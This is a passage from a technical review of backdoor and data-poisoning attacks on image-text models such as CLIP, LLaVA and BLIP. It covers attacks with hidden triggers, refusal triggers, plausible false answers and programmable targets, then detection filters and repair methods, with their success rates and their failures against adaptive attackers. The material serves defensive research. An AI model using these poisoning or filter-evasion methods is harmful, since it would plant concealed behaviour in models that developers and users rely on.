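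In the researchers' examples, models trained only with the next-word loss sometimes repeated the attacker's text or produced nonsense such as "eating a spoon". To prevent this, TrojVLM adds a second loss that compares the embedding of each predicted token with that of the correct one. The next-word loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, so it is the same whichever wrong tokens the model favors. The second loss is lower for a near miss, such as "puppy" instead of "dog", than for an unrelated word.

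The average damage was modest. On triggered Flickr8k pictures, training without the second loss lowered the CIDEr score by 3.6 points for the inserted word, 5.9 for the sentence and 2.3 for the web address. The score with the web address was still 113.3, close to the clean model's 113.5 on ordinary pictures. The success rate fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. A version of the *BadNets* attack that the researchers ran for comparison did more harm, with a score of 75.8 on triggered Flickr30k pictures.

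The model may also produce the phrase for ordinary pictures that have no trigger. This was the main problem in VLOOD, an attack that Lyu and colleagues designed for attackers who have a finished model but not its original training data.

### Attacking a model without its original data

In VLOOD, the attacker takes 3,000 examples from a public dataset, makes a poisoned copy of each and further trains an already trained model on all 6,000. The researchers then test the model on a different dataset. When trained with the next-word loss alone, the model wrote the attacker's phrase for 99.9% of Flickr8k pictures with the trigger patch, but also for 62.7% of those without it.

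VLOOD makes three changes to the training:

- On ordinary pictures, it penalises the model for giving different word probabilities from the original model.
- On triggered pictures, it compares token embeddings, much as TrojVLM does.
- As training proceeds, it shifts weight between the clean and poisoned examples, depending on which group the model handles worse.

When the researchers made only the first of the three changes, the phrase disappeared from captions for both ordinary and triggered pictures. With all three, it appeared for 99.9% of triggered pictures and no ordinary ones. Success rates on Flickr30k and COCO were 99.7% and 99.8%, and quality scores for ordinary captions stayed within about two points of the original model's on all three datasets.

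Performance on ordinary inputs fell more in question answering, where the model's score dropped from 45.0 to 39.4 on one dataset and from 66.1 to 60.9 on another. A buyer could notice this loss only by comparing the model with a clean version.

A backdoor can also affect ordinary pictures without changing the model's answers. *ProjLens* (2026) examined LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, after training only its projector. One backdoor made the model refuse to answer when a picture contained faint noise. The model still answered normally on ordinary pictures, so counting visible failures would not have revealed any change, but the length-adjusted probability of the refusal on those pictures had risen from 13.3% to 50.9%.

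### Why these poison rates cannot be compared with CLIP's

The poison rates in these studies are hundreds or thousands of times higher than the 0.01% that worked on CLIP. But the experiments assume different attackers and use much smaller datasets, so the higher rates don't mean that caption-writing models are harder to poison.

| Study | Share of poisoned examples | Who controls the training |
|---|---|---|
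| Li and colleagues | 30% | Victim |
| Fan and colleagues | 5%, or 2.1% on COCO | Victim |
| Lyu and colleagues, TrojVLM | 10% | Attacker |
| Lyu and colleagues, VLOOD | 50% | Attacker |
| *BackdoorVLM* | 1%, or about 5% for weak triggers | Victim |
| *ProjLens* | About 10% | Victim |

An attacker who trains and publishes the model has no reason to keep the poison rate low, because nobody else needs to see the data. The rate matters much more to an attacker who has to hide examples in someone else's dataset.

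The size of the dataset also matters. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) fine-tunes models on 3,000 examples for each attack. At its default poison rate of 10%, about 300 of these are poisoned, as many as in the banana example. But in the CLIP experiments, those 300 were among 3 million pairs used to train a model from scratch, while here they are mixed with about 2,700 clean examples in a short round of fine-tuning.

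Few of these studies tried to find the lowest poisoning rate that works. TrojVLM's success rate on captions rose only from 97.3% with 5% poisoning to 99.2% with 30%, and the researchers did not test rates below 5%. Fan and colleagues tested rates as low as 3%, and their attack still succeeded in 73% to 79% of cases. In *BackdoorVLM*, several image triggers did poorly at 1%, but all of them worked reliably on LLaVA-1.5 at about 5%. At that rate, performance on ordinary inputs varied considerably between triggers.

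A high poison rate does not guarantee success either. In *ProjLens*, a colour patch made the model append a phrase to 98.3% of captions, and a small icon made it describe a different picture in 97.0% of cases. But a small patch meant to trigger a refusal worked only 1.5% of the time. The phrase and refusal attacks used different datasets as well as different outputs, so the reason for the gap is unclear.

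### False answers that fit the picture

Inserted phrases are easy to filter out because they do not belong in the sentence. In *Phantasia*, Tran and Nguyen (2026) adapted a filter originally developed for text models. It uses a separate language model to measure how surprising a caption is, then removes each word in turn and measures again. If removing a word makes the caption much less surprising, the filter deletes that word. It repeats this until the sentence looks normal. The filter cut TrojVLM's success rate from 98.2% to 1.8% and VLOOD's from 93.2% to 2.9%.

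Tran and Nguyen then designed an attack whose output contains no such phrase. When the trigger is present, the model ignores the user's question and answers another one that the attacker chose in advance. For example, a driving system might ask which object is closest and be told which is second closest. The answer names a real object in the scene and reads naturally, but it is wrong. The filter removed nothing from these outputs.

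In this threat model, the attacker is a model provider with full control of training. Tran and Nguyen tested BLIP, BLIP-2 and LLaVA with half of the fine-tuning examples poisoned. Their main experiments used faint noise as the trigger, but a patch worked about as well on BLIP.

The reported success rates, unlike those of other attacks, measure how similar the model's output is to a reference answer to the attacker's question. On the question-answering dataset OK-VQA, the score was 73.1 for BLIP, 68.5 for BLIP-2 and 43.1 for LLaVA. For captions, the attacker's hidden instruction was to write an advertising slogan inspired by the scene. The scores were only 11 to 20, although an automatic judge classified every output as following the instruction. A low score does not mean that the attack failed, because two good slogans for the same picture may have few words in common.

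Most of the effect seems to come from the poisoned examples rather than the new training method. Tran and Nguyen tested a simple adaptation of *BadNets* on the same task, and it scored 72.7 on OK-VQA with BLIP, almost as high as their own method. Attackers may therefore not need specialised training to produce false answers that fit the picture, but all of these tests used high poison rates.

### Choosing the output after training

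In all the attacks so far, the attacker decides before training what the trigger will do. *MTAttack* (2025) extends this to several triggers, each with its own target, but the targets are still fixed after training.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed this limit in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* with what they call a programmable backdoor. Their poisoned model learns a general rule that the trigger specifies the caption, instead of memorising particular trigger-caption pairs, so the attacker can choose a new caption after training and make a trigger for it.

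The researchers tested the attack with target captions that had not appeared in the poisoned data. On LLaVA-1.6, it succeeded in 92.0% of cases with a conspicuous trigger and 86.0% with a faint one. Multi-target versions of TrojVLM and *MTAttack* succeeded in 97.6% and 100% of cases, respectively, for targets used in training, but in no cases for a new target.

Lin and colleagues count an output as a success if its meaning is close enough to the target caption, as measured by a separate model that compares sentences. This is a looser standard than TrojVLM's, which requires the exact phrase. A model without a backdoor also met the looser standard for 43.3% of pictures with the conspicuous trigger, but for only 1.7% of those with the faint one, so the result for the faint trigger is better evidence that the poisoning caused the behaviour.

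The attacker in this study is weaker than in TrojVLM, VLOOD or *Phantasia*, because it only adds examples to a fine-tuning set and the victim trains the model as usual. However, that set was small, with 3,500 clean pairs before poisoning. The poisoned models did about as well as the clean one on general tests. On GQA, a test of questions about pictures, they scored 60.1 and 60.5, compared with 60.2 for the clean model.

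A programmable backdoor would make it harder to assess what a poisoned model might do, because the training data contain examples of the rule but not the captions that the attacker will choose later. An investigator who discovers TrojVLM's phrase, by contrast, knows what that attack produces.

### Which models researchers have tested

Much of the evidence comes from BLIP-2 and early versions of LLaVA, both released in 2023, but later studies include newer open models. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) tests Qwen2.5-VL-3B as well as BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5, again training only the adaptor. Lin and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL, the most recent model in these experiments. On Flickr8k, their attack on Qwen3-VL succeeded 80.3% of the time with the conspicuous trigger and 77.7% with the faint one, somewhat less often than on LLaVA-1.6.

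None of the studies attacked a commercial model such as those from OpenAI or Google, because outsiders cannot retrain these models on poisoned data in the same way. In the experiments on BLIP-2, LLaVA and Qwen, the researchers added the backdoor after the model's main training. They did not put poisoned captions into the web data that such a model learns from first, so it is unknown how many would be needed there or whether the backdoor would survive later training.

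## Finding poisoned pairs in the training data

A developer who suspects that a dataset is poisoned doesn't know the patch, the target or the number of poisoned pairs. But a dirty-label attack relies on false captions, so the simplest check is to measure how well each picture and caption match.

### Checking captions against pictures

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2022) used a pretrained CLIP model for this check. The researchers had paired sheep captions with aeroplane pictures, without any patch, so that a search for sheep would return aeroplanes. They measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between each picture and its caption. Correct pairs centred on about 0.75 and poisoned ones on about 0.85, so the researchers discarded every pair above 0.80. Without the filter, the first aeroplane ranked about second on average in the results for a sheep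 caption. After filtering and retraining, it ranked about 49th, close to its rank of 51st with a clean model.

The two averages are close together, and in a web dataset the groups overlap. Bansal and colleagues used OpenAI's CLIP to search the 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions, 1,500 of which were patched pictures with false captions. They flagged the 10,000 pairs whose picture and caption matched worst. These included 970 of the poisoned pairs (64.7%) and 9,030 unpoisoned ones.

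This filter was the first step of a defence adapted from Anti-Backdoor Learning, which finds suspicious examples and then trains the model to unlearn them. Here, the second step pushed the similarity between each flagged picture and its caption towards 0. It made no difference, because the 530 poisoned pairs the filter missed were enough for an attack success rate of 99.9%.

A filter that discards more of the data catches more of the poisoned pairs. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* tested caption matching on Conceptual Captions with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned. It reported the AUC, which is the probability that a random poisoned pair gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one (guessing gives 50%). The AUC was 99.6% for a patch with false captions, but catching every poisoned pair also meant discarding 34.1% of the clean ones.

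Caption matching can't be expected to find poisoned pairs whose captions are true. When Bansal and colleagues put the patch on 1,500 pictures that already had banana captions, their filter flagged three of them, while picking 10,000 pairs at random would have caught about five.

### When the scoring model has learned the poison

The model that scores the pairs must not have trained on the poisoned data. In the banana example, the patched dog and its banana caption had a similarity of 0.1 before the model learned the patch and 0.7 afterwards. An ordinary dog picture and its correct caption had a similarity of 0.3, so after training, a filter that discards poor matches would discard the correct pair before the poisoned one.

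Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, measured how quickly this happens. They trained CLIP for one epoch on a million pairs, some of them poisoned, and used that model to filter out the pairs it rated as the worst matches. They set the cutoff using knowledge of which pairs were poisoned, which no real defender has. Even so, discarding 75% of the poisoned pairs would have meant discarding 15.7% of the clean pairs at a poison rate of 0.005%, 44.3% at 0.01% and 98.3% at 0.1%. They retrained only at the lowest rate, and the targeted poisoning still succeeded for more than half of the chosen pictures.

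If poisoned pairs match too well, a filter could look for the best matches instead of the worst. Bansal and colleagues tried this on 1.5 million pairs, 1,000 of which carried a faint noise trigger. The 5,000 best matches after eight epochs included 368 poisoned pairs, and the attack still succeeded 98.5% of the time. In further tests, the best epoch for detection varied with the number of poisoned pairs, which a defender doesn't know.

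The studies also disagree about the early stages of training. Bansal and colleagues found that the similarity between image and caption rose much faster in poisoned pairs than in clean ones, while Yang and colleagues found that it rose more slowly at first. This may be because the attacks differed. Bansal and colleagues used triggers with stock captions, while Yang and colleagues followed a single picture of a deer paired with assorted captions about trucks.

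### Comparing a picture with its neighbours

Huang and colleagues developed a detector that works because the model has learned the poison. It ignores whether the caption fits and looks for pictures whose embeddings are unusually isolated. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train CLIP on the suspect data in the ordinary way.
2. Draw a random batch of 2,048 pairs and compute the embeddings of all its pictures and captions.
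3. For each picture, find the k nearest embeddings in the batch, with k = 16, and note the distance to the k-th one.
4. Compare that distance with the same distance for each of those neighbours.

The comparison uses a score from 2014 called the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF):

SLOF(q) = (1/k) · Σ k-dist(q) / k-dist(o), summed over the k nearest neighbours o of q

Here k-dist is the distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour. A score near 1 means a picture is about as isolated as its neighbours, and a higher score means it is more isolated. The following example uses invented distances and k = 3.

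| Picture | Its k-dist | Its neighbours' k-dists | Ratios | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | 0.5 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.625 | 1.25, 1, 0.8 | 1.02 |
| Unusual but clean picture | 1.2 | 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 | 1.2, 1, 0.8 | 1.00 |
| Patched dog | 1.2 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 3, 2.4, 2 | 2.47 |

The unusual picture and the patched dog are equally far from their neighbours, so distance alone could not separate them. But the unusual picture lies in a region where all the embeddings are far apart, while the patched dog's neighbours are close to other embeddings.

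### Why rare poison stands out

Carlini and Terzis found that patched pictures have similar embeddings, so a search through the whole dataset would find other patched pictures near each one. In the random batch, a patched picture is usually the only one. At a poison rate of 0.01%, the probability that the other 2,047 pictures in the batch are all clean is 0.9999^2047, or about 81%. The patched picture's nearest neighbours are then clean, and the trigger has moved its embedding far from theirs.

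As the poison rate rises, more patched pictures appear in the same batch and become one another's neighbours. The table shows the average number of other poisoned pictures in a poisoned picture's batch and the AUC that Huang and colleagues measured for the patch.

| Poison rate | Other poisoned pictures in the batch | AUC with k = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 99.86% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 100% |
| 1% | 20 | 100% |
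| 5% | 102 | 99.87% |
| 10% | 205 | 63.0% |

At a 10% poisoning rate, raising k to 256 brought the AUC back to 99.99%, because a typical batch has fewer than 256 poisoned pictures, so the k-th neighbour is clean again. This doesn't explain why detection still worked at 5%, since the 20 or so poisoned pictures in a batch already outnumber the 16 neighbours at about 1%. An attacker is unlikely to control such a large share of a web dataset anyway.

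### How well it detects false and true captions

In tests of the patch on Conceptual Captions, detection with SLOF was harder when the captions were true and when the image encoder was a vision transformer.

| Image encoder | Captions | AUC | Clean pairs flagged when catching 95% of the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | False | 99.9% | 0.25% |
| ResNet-50 | True | 97.1% | 11.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | False | 96.4% | 22.9% |
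| ViT-B/16 | True | 71.5% | 79.1% |

The detector's AUC is lowest for an attack that succeeded on only 19% of triggered pictures. A model that has barely learned the patch is unlikely to separate patched pictures from the rest, so they are harder to detect. The same data could still poison a different model that learns the patch better. Huang and colleagues recommend running the detector with ResNet-50 and then training whichever encoder the developer wants on the cleaned data.

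A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms because poisoned pairs are so rare. In the table's best case, the detector flags 95% of the 230 poisoned pairs, or about 219, but also 0.25% of the 2.3 million clean pairs, or about 5,750. The developer would discard about 26 clean pairs for every poisoned one, so a flagged pair would be weak evidence of an attack.

On CC12M, the AUC was 99.5% for false captions and 89.7% for true ones. On RedCaps it was 93.7% and 89.3%.

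Some detectors designed for ordinary classifiers did much worse. Cognitive Distillation searches for the smallest part of a picture that preserves the model's output. Its AUC for false captions was 97.2% on ResNet-50 but only 8.4% on ViT-B/16, where it rated most poisoned pictures as less suspicious than clean ones. It also took 11 hours, while SLOF took 15 minutes on four GPUs. Neither time includes training the first model, which took about 100 GPU hours.

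### Removing the most suspicious tenth

To test whether detection stops an attack, Huang and colleagues discarded the most suspicious 10% of the data and trained a new ResNet-50 model on the rest. They ranked the pairs with DAO, a refinement of SLOF that also accounts for how the number of neighbours grows with distance. The patch attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0% with false captions and from 95% to 0% with true ones. Seven of the nine attacks they tested ended with success rates below 1%. The exceptions were the Nashville photo filter, at 9.6%, and a combination of three triggers with different targets, at 15%.

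Discarding 230,000 pairs to remove 230 poisoned ones lowered clean accuracy only from 17.0% to 16.2%. Many of the discarded pairs, such as those with placeholder images, were probably useless anyway. But a model with 17% accuracy is a poor test of whether the filter also removed rare and valuable examples. Against the patch with false captions, discarding 1% was enough.

### The birthday-cake backdoor

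Huang and colleagues found the accidental birthday-cake backdoor when they ran the detector on Conceptual Captions without adding any poison. They ranked the pictures by DAO score and checked the top of the list by hand. There they found the placeholder images and the 798 similar pictures of a cake with number-shaped candles, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon".

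The captions describe these cake pictures correctly, so a caption-matching filter would not be expected to flag them. The neighbour-based detector flagged them because, like an attacker's pictures, they have few similar pictures in the same batch. Although there are hundreds of them, a random batch of 2,048 contains fewer than one other cake picture on average.

To test whether models had learned the cake as a trigger, the researchers adapted Neural Cleanse, a method for reconstructing triggers from a trained classifier. They started from a cake picture and adjusted a pattern and its mask over 250 steps so that any photograph carrying the pattern would match the cake caption. Penalties kept the mask small and the pattern smooth. They applied this method to their own model and to a public model that other people had trained on CC12M using OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP.

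The pattern recovered from the OpenCLIP model made 98.9% of ImageNet test pictures match the cake caption, so anyone who downloaded that model probably received a working backdoor that nobody had planted.

### Limiting the harm during training

Another approach keeps the suspicious pairs but changes how the model learns from them. RoCLIP, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2023, draws on a changing pool of random captions that is 2% of the size of the dataset. In every third epoch, it pairs each picture with the most similar caption from this pool instead of its own. A patched dog with a banana caption is then likely to be paired with a caption about dogs, as long as the model has not yet learned to link the patch with bananas. RoCLIP also crops, recolours and blurs the pictures and slightly rewrites the captions.

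On a million pairs, this defense reduced the success rate of a patch attack from 78% to 0%, and that of targeted poisoning from 15 of 16 chosen pictures to 2. The caption pool may not account for most of the reduction. In a smaller experiment, altering the pictures and captions without the pool reduced the patch's success rate from 42.3% to 0.3%, and the pool alone reduced it to 0.7%.

The same researchers later criticised RoCLIP in *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2024), finding that it lowered zero-shot accuracy by an average of 9.7 percentage points across ten datasets. They had trained RoCLIP for half as many epochs as the other models because longer training made the attacks more successful. The shorter training may account for part of the loss.

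Their replacement, SafeCLIP, tries never to train on a poisoned picture and its caption together. For the first five epochs, it trains the image encoder only on pictures and the text encoder only on captions, so each encoder learns to group similar items, such as dogs or bananas. It then loosely connects the two encoders with one pass of normal CLIP training at a very low learning rate. Next, SafeCLIP sorts the pairs by how well they match. It continues normal training on the best matches, called the "safe" set, and keeps training on the pictures and captions of the other pairs separately. The safe set grows by 1% of the data per epoch.

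SafeCLIP needs its slow start because, at a poison rate of 0.01%, one epoch of normal training made poisoned pairs impossible to distinguish from clean ones. In one test, 0.000375% of the pairs in its first safe set were poisoned, compared with 0.05% in the full data. On Conceptual Captions, SafeCLIP reduced the success rates of four backdoor attacks from 58–100% to at most 0.3%, and average zero-shot accuracy was slightly higher than with normal training.

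Huang and colleagues could not reproduce such complete protection when they tested both methods on their own attacks. They also compared the methods with removing 10% of the data. The table shows attack success rates, with clean accuracy for the patch attack in the last column.

| Defence | Patch, false captions | Patch, true captions | Blended picture | Targeted poisoning | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
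| None | 100% | 95.0% | 75.9% | 100% | 17.0% |
| RoCLIP | 0.1% | 0.0% | 51.4% | 100% | 12.8% |
| SafeCLIP | 0.0% | 19.9% | 53.6% | 100% | 17.2% |
| Removing 10% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 16.2% |

Both defences stopped the patch with false captions, so the disagreement is about the other attacks. The result for targeted poisoning is apparently based on a single picture. SafeCLIP's weakness against true captions is easier to understand, because the method relies on the image and caption in a poisoned pair matching badly. As a detector, its sorting step had an AUC of 83.4% for false captions and 46.9% for true ones, which is slightly worse than guessing.

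### Comparing suspicious captions with one another

*When Modalities Fail to Tango* starts from caption matching but adds a second test for the many pairs with ambiguous scores. Its method, CASCADE, assumes that poisoned captions resemble one another because they all describe the same target.

In its first stage, CASCADE uses part of an existing captioning model to convert each picture's embedding into the text embedding that a fitting caption might have. It then measures how similar the picture is to this generated embedding and to its actual caption. A large difference between the two similarities suggests a false caption. CASCADE accepts the pairs that are clearly clean and uses the 100 with the largest differences as examples of poison.

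The second stage compares each remaining caption with those 100. Its score α is 1 minus its average similarity to them, so a caption that resembles them has a low score. CASCADE then applies conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns the score into a p-value by ranking it among the scores of the reference captions:

p = (1 + number of reference captions with a score of at least α) / 101

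Suppose a caption about dogs scores higher than all 100 references. Its p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01, so CASCADE accepts the pair as clean at a threshold of 0.05. If 60 of the references score at least as high as a caption about bananas, that caption's p-value is 61/101, or about 0.6, and CASCADE flags the pair.

In theory, a threshold of 0.05 means that CASCADE accepts at most 5% of the poisoned pairs it tests. This guarantee requires the reference captions to be statistically interchangeable with the other poisoned captions. But the references are the 100 most mismatched pairs, not a random sample of the poisoned ones, and some may be ordinary web errors.

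The researchers tested CASCADE against nine attacks on Conceptual Captions. To catch every poisoned pair, it had to discard an average of 5.8% of the clean ones, and its average AUC was 98.7%. Poisoned pairs with true captions were again harder to detect, with 11.5% of clean pairs discarded and an AUC of 94.5%. Filtering reduced the average attack success rate from 80.4% to 0.12%. Attackers who knew how CASCADE worked could raise the share of clean pairs discarded to 11.4%.

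These tests used a poison rate of 0.5%, as well as other rates between 0.3% and 10%. In a dataset of 3 million pairs, 0.5% is 15,000 poisoned pairs, 50 times as many as the 300 in the banana example. With only 300, ordinary errors might make up most of the 100 reference pairs, and the second stage would then search for the wrong captions.

In the same study, DAO discarded an average of 7.9% of clean pairs, so CASCADE's advantage was modest. DAO did better on the patch attack, discarding 2.1% of clean pairs compared with CASCADE's 3.5%. But one of the DAO figures for that attack must be wrong, because a detector that catches all the poison while flagging only 2.1% of clean pairs has an AUC of at least 97.9%, and the study gives 95.3%.

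### Combining several signals

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for traces that poisoned examples leave across a dataset. An attack needs many examples that teach the model the same thing, and this repetition can be visible even if each example looks normal. It uses pretrained encoders, so the developer doesn't have to train a model on the suspect data first.

TraceGuard measures six features of each example. Some compare the neighbours of the picture with those of the text. In the banana example, the pictures most similar to a patched dog have captions about dogs, while the captions most similar to its own belong to pictures of bananas. Other features measure whether the text contains a phrase that recurs across the dataset, and whether deleting a phrase would make the text fit the picture's neighbours better. TraceGuard turns the features into five rankings and looks for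 examples near the top of several. It then determines how much data to remove without being given the poison rate.

TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones across 19 attacks on image-text models of both kinds. Caption matching did equally well on some attacks but failed on others.

| Attack | Poison removed by caption matching | Poison removed by TraceGuard | Clean data removed by TraceGuard |
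|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on CLIP | 97.4% | 100% | 4.5% |
| TrojVLM | 6.6% | 100% | 0% |
| *CBV* | 7.6% | 90.0% | 5.8% |
| Average of all 19 | 36.5% | 98.4% | 5.4% |

TrojVLM's captions still match their pictures fairly well, but the repeated phrase gives the attack away.

Removing most of the poisoned examples does not always stop an attack. TraceGuard detected 91.3% of the poisoned examples from *ToxicTextCLIP*, but the attack's success rate was 93.1% before filtering and 94.0% afterwards. In a separate test, removing all the poisoned examples reduced the success rate to 1.6%.

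Li and colleagues also report conditions in which TraceGuard fails. For one attack, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four poison rates they tested below 5%. An attacker who knew the method could reduce detection of another attack from 100% to 12.7%. TraceGuard also removes 5% to 10% of a clean dataset from one source and 20% of one from mixed sources, so a developer can't conclude from its removals that anyone attacked the data.

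In their comparison, the neighbour-based detector from Huang and colleagues found only 4.8% of the patched pairs while removing 5.0% of the clean ones, which is no better than chance. This contradicts the AUC of 99.9% in the original study. The choice of encoder may explain the difference. The detector relies on a model that has learned the patch, and an encoder that never trained on the poisoned data would have no basis for isolating the patched pictures.

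## Repairing a model that has already been poisoned

Filtering helps a developer who still has the training data and the resources to retrain the model. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has neither, so researchers have looked for ways to remove a backdoor from the weights. Most of these repairs involve a little more training. They differ in how much clean data they need and in what the defender must know about the attack.

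### Why training on clean pairs hardly helps

In 2023, Bansal and colleagues tried the obvious repair, which is to continue CLIP's ordinary training on pairs known to be clean. For a model poisoned with 1,500 pairs, ten epochs on 100,000 clean pairs lowered the attack success rate only from 99.9% to 99.8%.

The banana example explains this result. Training changes the patch's contribution to an embedding only when a picture with the patch produces a loss, and no clean picture contains the patch. A model that outputs "banana" whenever the checkerboard patch appears therefore has the same loss on clean pairs as a model unaffected by the patch, so the gradient does not correct this response.

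Ordinary training can still weaken a backdoor as a side effect, presumably because it changes weights that the backdoor also uses. In *GARD*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a backdoored vision transformer on 500,000 clean pairs, and the patch's success rate fell from 99.9% to 44.1%. With 20,000 clean pictures, the rate stayed at 99.7%. They had added the backdoor to OpenAI's finished CLIP model, and a backdoor added that late may be easier to remove than one the model learned from scratch.

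### Matching each item with an altered copy

CleanCLIP, the repair that Bansal and colleagues proposed, keeps CLIP's ordinary loss and adds a second one:

L = λ₁ · L_CLIP + λ₂ · L_self

The second loss is also a contrastive loss, but it matches pictures with pictures and captions with captions. Software makes an altered copy of each picture, for instance by rotating it or changing its colours, and of each caption, for instance by swapping in synonyms. The model is then trained to match each picture to its own copy among all the altered pictures in the batch, and each caption to its own copy among all the altered captions.

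To recognise the right copy, the image encoder has to rely on what a picture and its copy have in common, which is mostly the content. This comparison doesn't use captions, so a link between the patch and sentences about bananas does not lower the loss. Bansal and colleagues argue that training on pictures and texts separately in this way breaks the link.

They tested the two losses separately and together on the model trained on 3 million pairs.

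| Training on 100,000 clean pairs | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 19.1% |
| Ordinary loss only | 99.8% | 18.5% |
| Altered copies only | 0.9% | 13.1% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 10.5% | 18.1% |

The second loss removes the backdoor but also weakens the model's ability to match pictures with captions, which lowers clean accuracy. The ordinary loss preserves that ability but leaves some of the backdoor in place. The second loss helped little without clean data. When Bansal and colleagues included it in the original training on poisoned pairs, the attack still succeeded 90.7% of the time.

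They also repaired a backdoored version of OpenAI's CLIP model, which was trained on 400 million pairs. After tuning on 250,000 clean pairs, the attack's success rate fell from 94.6% to 17%, and clean accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%. The attack is much weaker, but the patch still works on about one picture in six, so the model is hardly safe.

CleanCLIP requires the model's weights and clean image-text pairs, but the defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the target. The source of the pairs affects how well the repair works. With 100,000 pairs from COCO instead of Conceptual Captions, the patch still succeeded 29.3% of the time. With pairs from SBU Captions, which was collected from the web like Conceptual Captions, the success rate was 2.5%. Clean accuracy dropped to about 15% in both cases.

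### Fine-tuning on labelled pictures

Bansal and colleagues had more success using labeled images. They trained the image encoder as an ordinary classifier on 50,000 clean ImageNet pictures, 50 for each class, and the patch's success rate fell to 0%. The success rates of blended and warped triggers also fell to 0%, and the rate for a patch paired with true captions fell to 0.17%.

Unlike a linear probe, which leaves a poisoned encoder as it is, this repair changes the encoder itself.

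The repair produces a classifier for a fixed list of classes, so the defender loses zero-shot classification. It also needs labeled pictures for every class, and accuracy depends heavily on how many each class has. The repaired model reached 40.9% accuracy with 50 pictures per class but only 12.4% with five, below the 19.1% that the poisoned model achieved without any labels. The repair removed the backdoor in both cases.

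### Visible patches can be harder to remove

When clean data was limited, a checkerboard in the corner of a picture was harder to remove with CleanCLIP than a faint overlay or a slight warp, even though a person can spot the checkerboard much more easily.

| Trigger | Success after tuning on 10,000 clean pairs | 50,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, false captions | 53.0% | 50.3% | 10.5% |
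| Patch, true captions | 27.5% | 20.3% | 11.1% |
| Blended noise | 5.9% | 1.7% | 7.2% |
| Warped picture | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the figure for blended noise with 100,000 pairs is 9.8%.)

Later tests only partly confirm the earlier results. In the GARD study, Wang and colleagues ran CleanCLIP with 20,000 clean pictures, and afterward a patch still worked 99.8% of the time and a blended trigger 33.4%. But a regular wave pattern over the whole picture also still worked 91.0% of the time, so trigger size alone can't explain the difference. In *InverTune*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave CleanCLIP 500,000 pairs and found the opposite order, with the patch still working 4.6% of the time and the blended trigger 52.4%. Patches seem to be hard to remove mainly when the defender has little clean data.

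### Perturb and Recover

CleanCLIP's explanation doesn't account for why the model stops responding to the patch, since the altered copies don't contain it either. Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, suspected that the alterations happen to resemble the triggers in the standard tests. Those triggers consist of random noise, and CleanCLIP's picture-altering software probably adds similar distortions. A model that learns to ignore such distortions would also ignore the trigger.

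If that is right, the repair should fail on a trigger unlike any of the alterations. Singh and colleagues replaced the noise with coloured stripes and repaired OpenAI's CLIP model, which had a ResNet-50 image encoder, using 250,000 clean pairs. The table compares CleanCLIP with their own method, PAR.

| Trigger | No repair | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.2% | 14.5% | 6.3% |
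| Striped patch | 99.8% | 62.3% | 42.4% |
| Noise blended over the picture | 99.4% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Stripes blended over the picture | 95.6% | 61.8% | 0.1% |

Giving CleanCLIP's second loss more weight didn't help against the striped patch, even when the weight was high enough to harm clean accuracy. Adding stripes to the list of alterations removed the backdoor triggered by blended stripes, but the repair still failed on a text watermark. This is good evidence that the repair depends on which alterations are on the list. That limits its practical use, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't add it to the list.

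Singh and colleagues also complained that strong alterations can make a caption false. Recolouring a picture can falsify the caption "a red car", and mirroring it can falsify "a dog to the left of a tree". This doesn't matter for a classifier that only has to output "car" or "dog".

PAR therefore does without strong alterations (it uses only faint noise and a small cut-out). It pushes the whole model away from its poisoned state while the clean pairs keep it useful:

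L_PAR = L_CLIP − ½ (S_image + S_text)

S_image is the average squared distance between the current model's and the poisoned model's embeddings of the same clean pictures, and S_text is the same measure for captions. Because of the minus sign, a larger distance lowers the loss. Each term switches off once it exceeds 2.15, and when both are off, training only matches pictures with captions.

A squared distance of 2.15 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 1 − 2.15/2 = −0.075, so the average embedding ends up slightly more than a right angle away from where it started. CLIP can still work after this change because it only compares pictures with captions, and the two can still match if both have moved. The clean pairs rebuild that matching. Because they contain no patches, they can't rebuild the backdoor, just as they couldn't correct it before.

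Clean accuracy fell from about 57.5% to between 53% and 54%, about the same as with CleanCLIP. PAR was better at removing every trigger in the comparison, but its 42.4% for the striped patch is still poor. Raising the limit lowers that figure further but also reduces clean accuracy more.

PAR needs the model's weights and clean image-text pairs, but no knowledge of the attack. The pairs can be synthetic. Singh and colleagues tested synthetic pairs, with images generated from captions, on a vision transformer poisoned with the striped patch. The attack's success rate was 15.9% after PAR with 250,000 synthetic pairs, compared with 50.1% after the same number of real pairs. Clean accuracy on ImageNet was also lower with synthetic pairs, at 50.0% compared with 54.4%.

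### Searching for the backdoor before removing it

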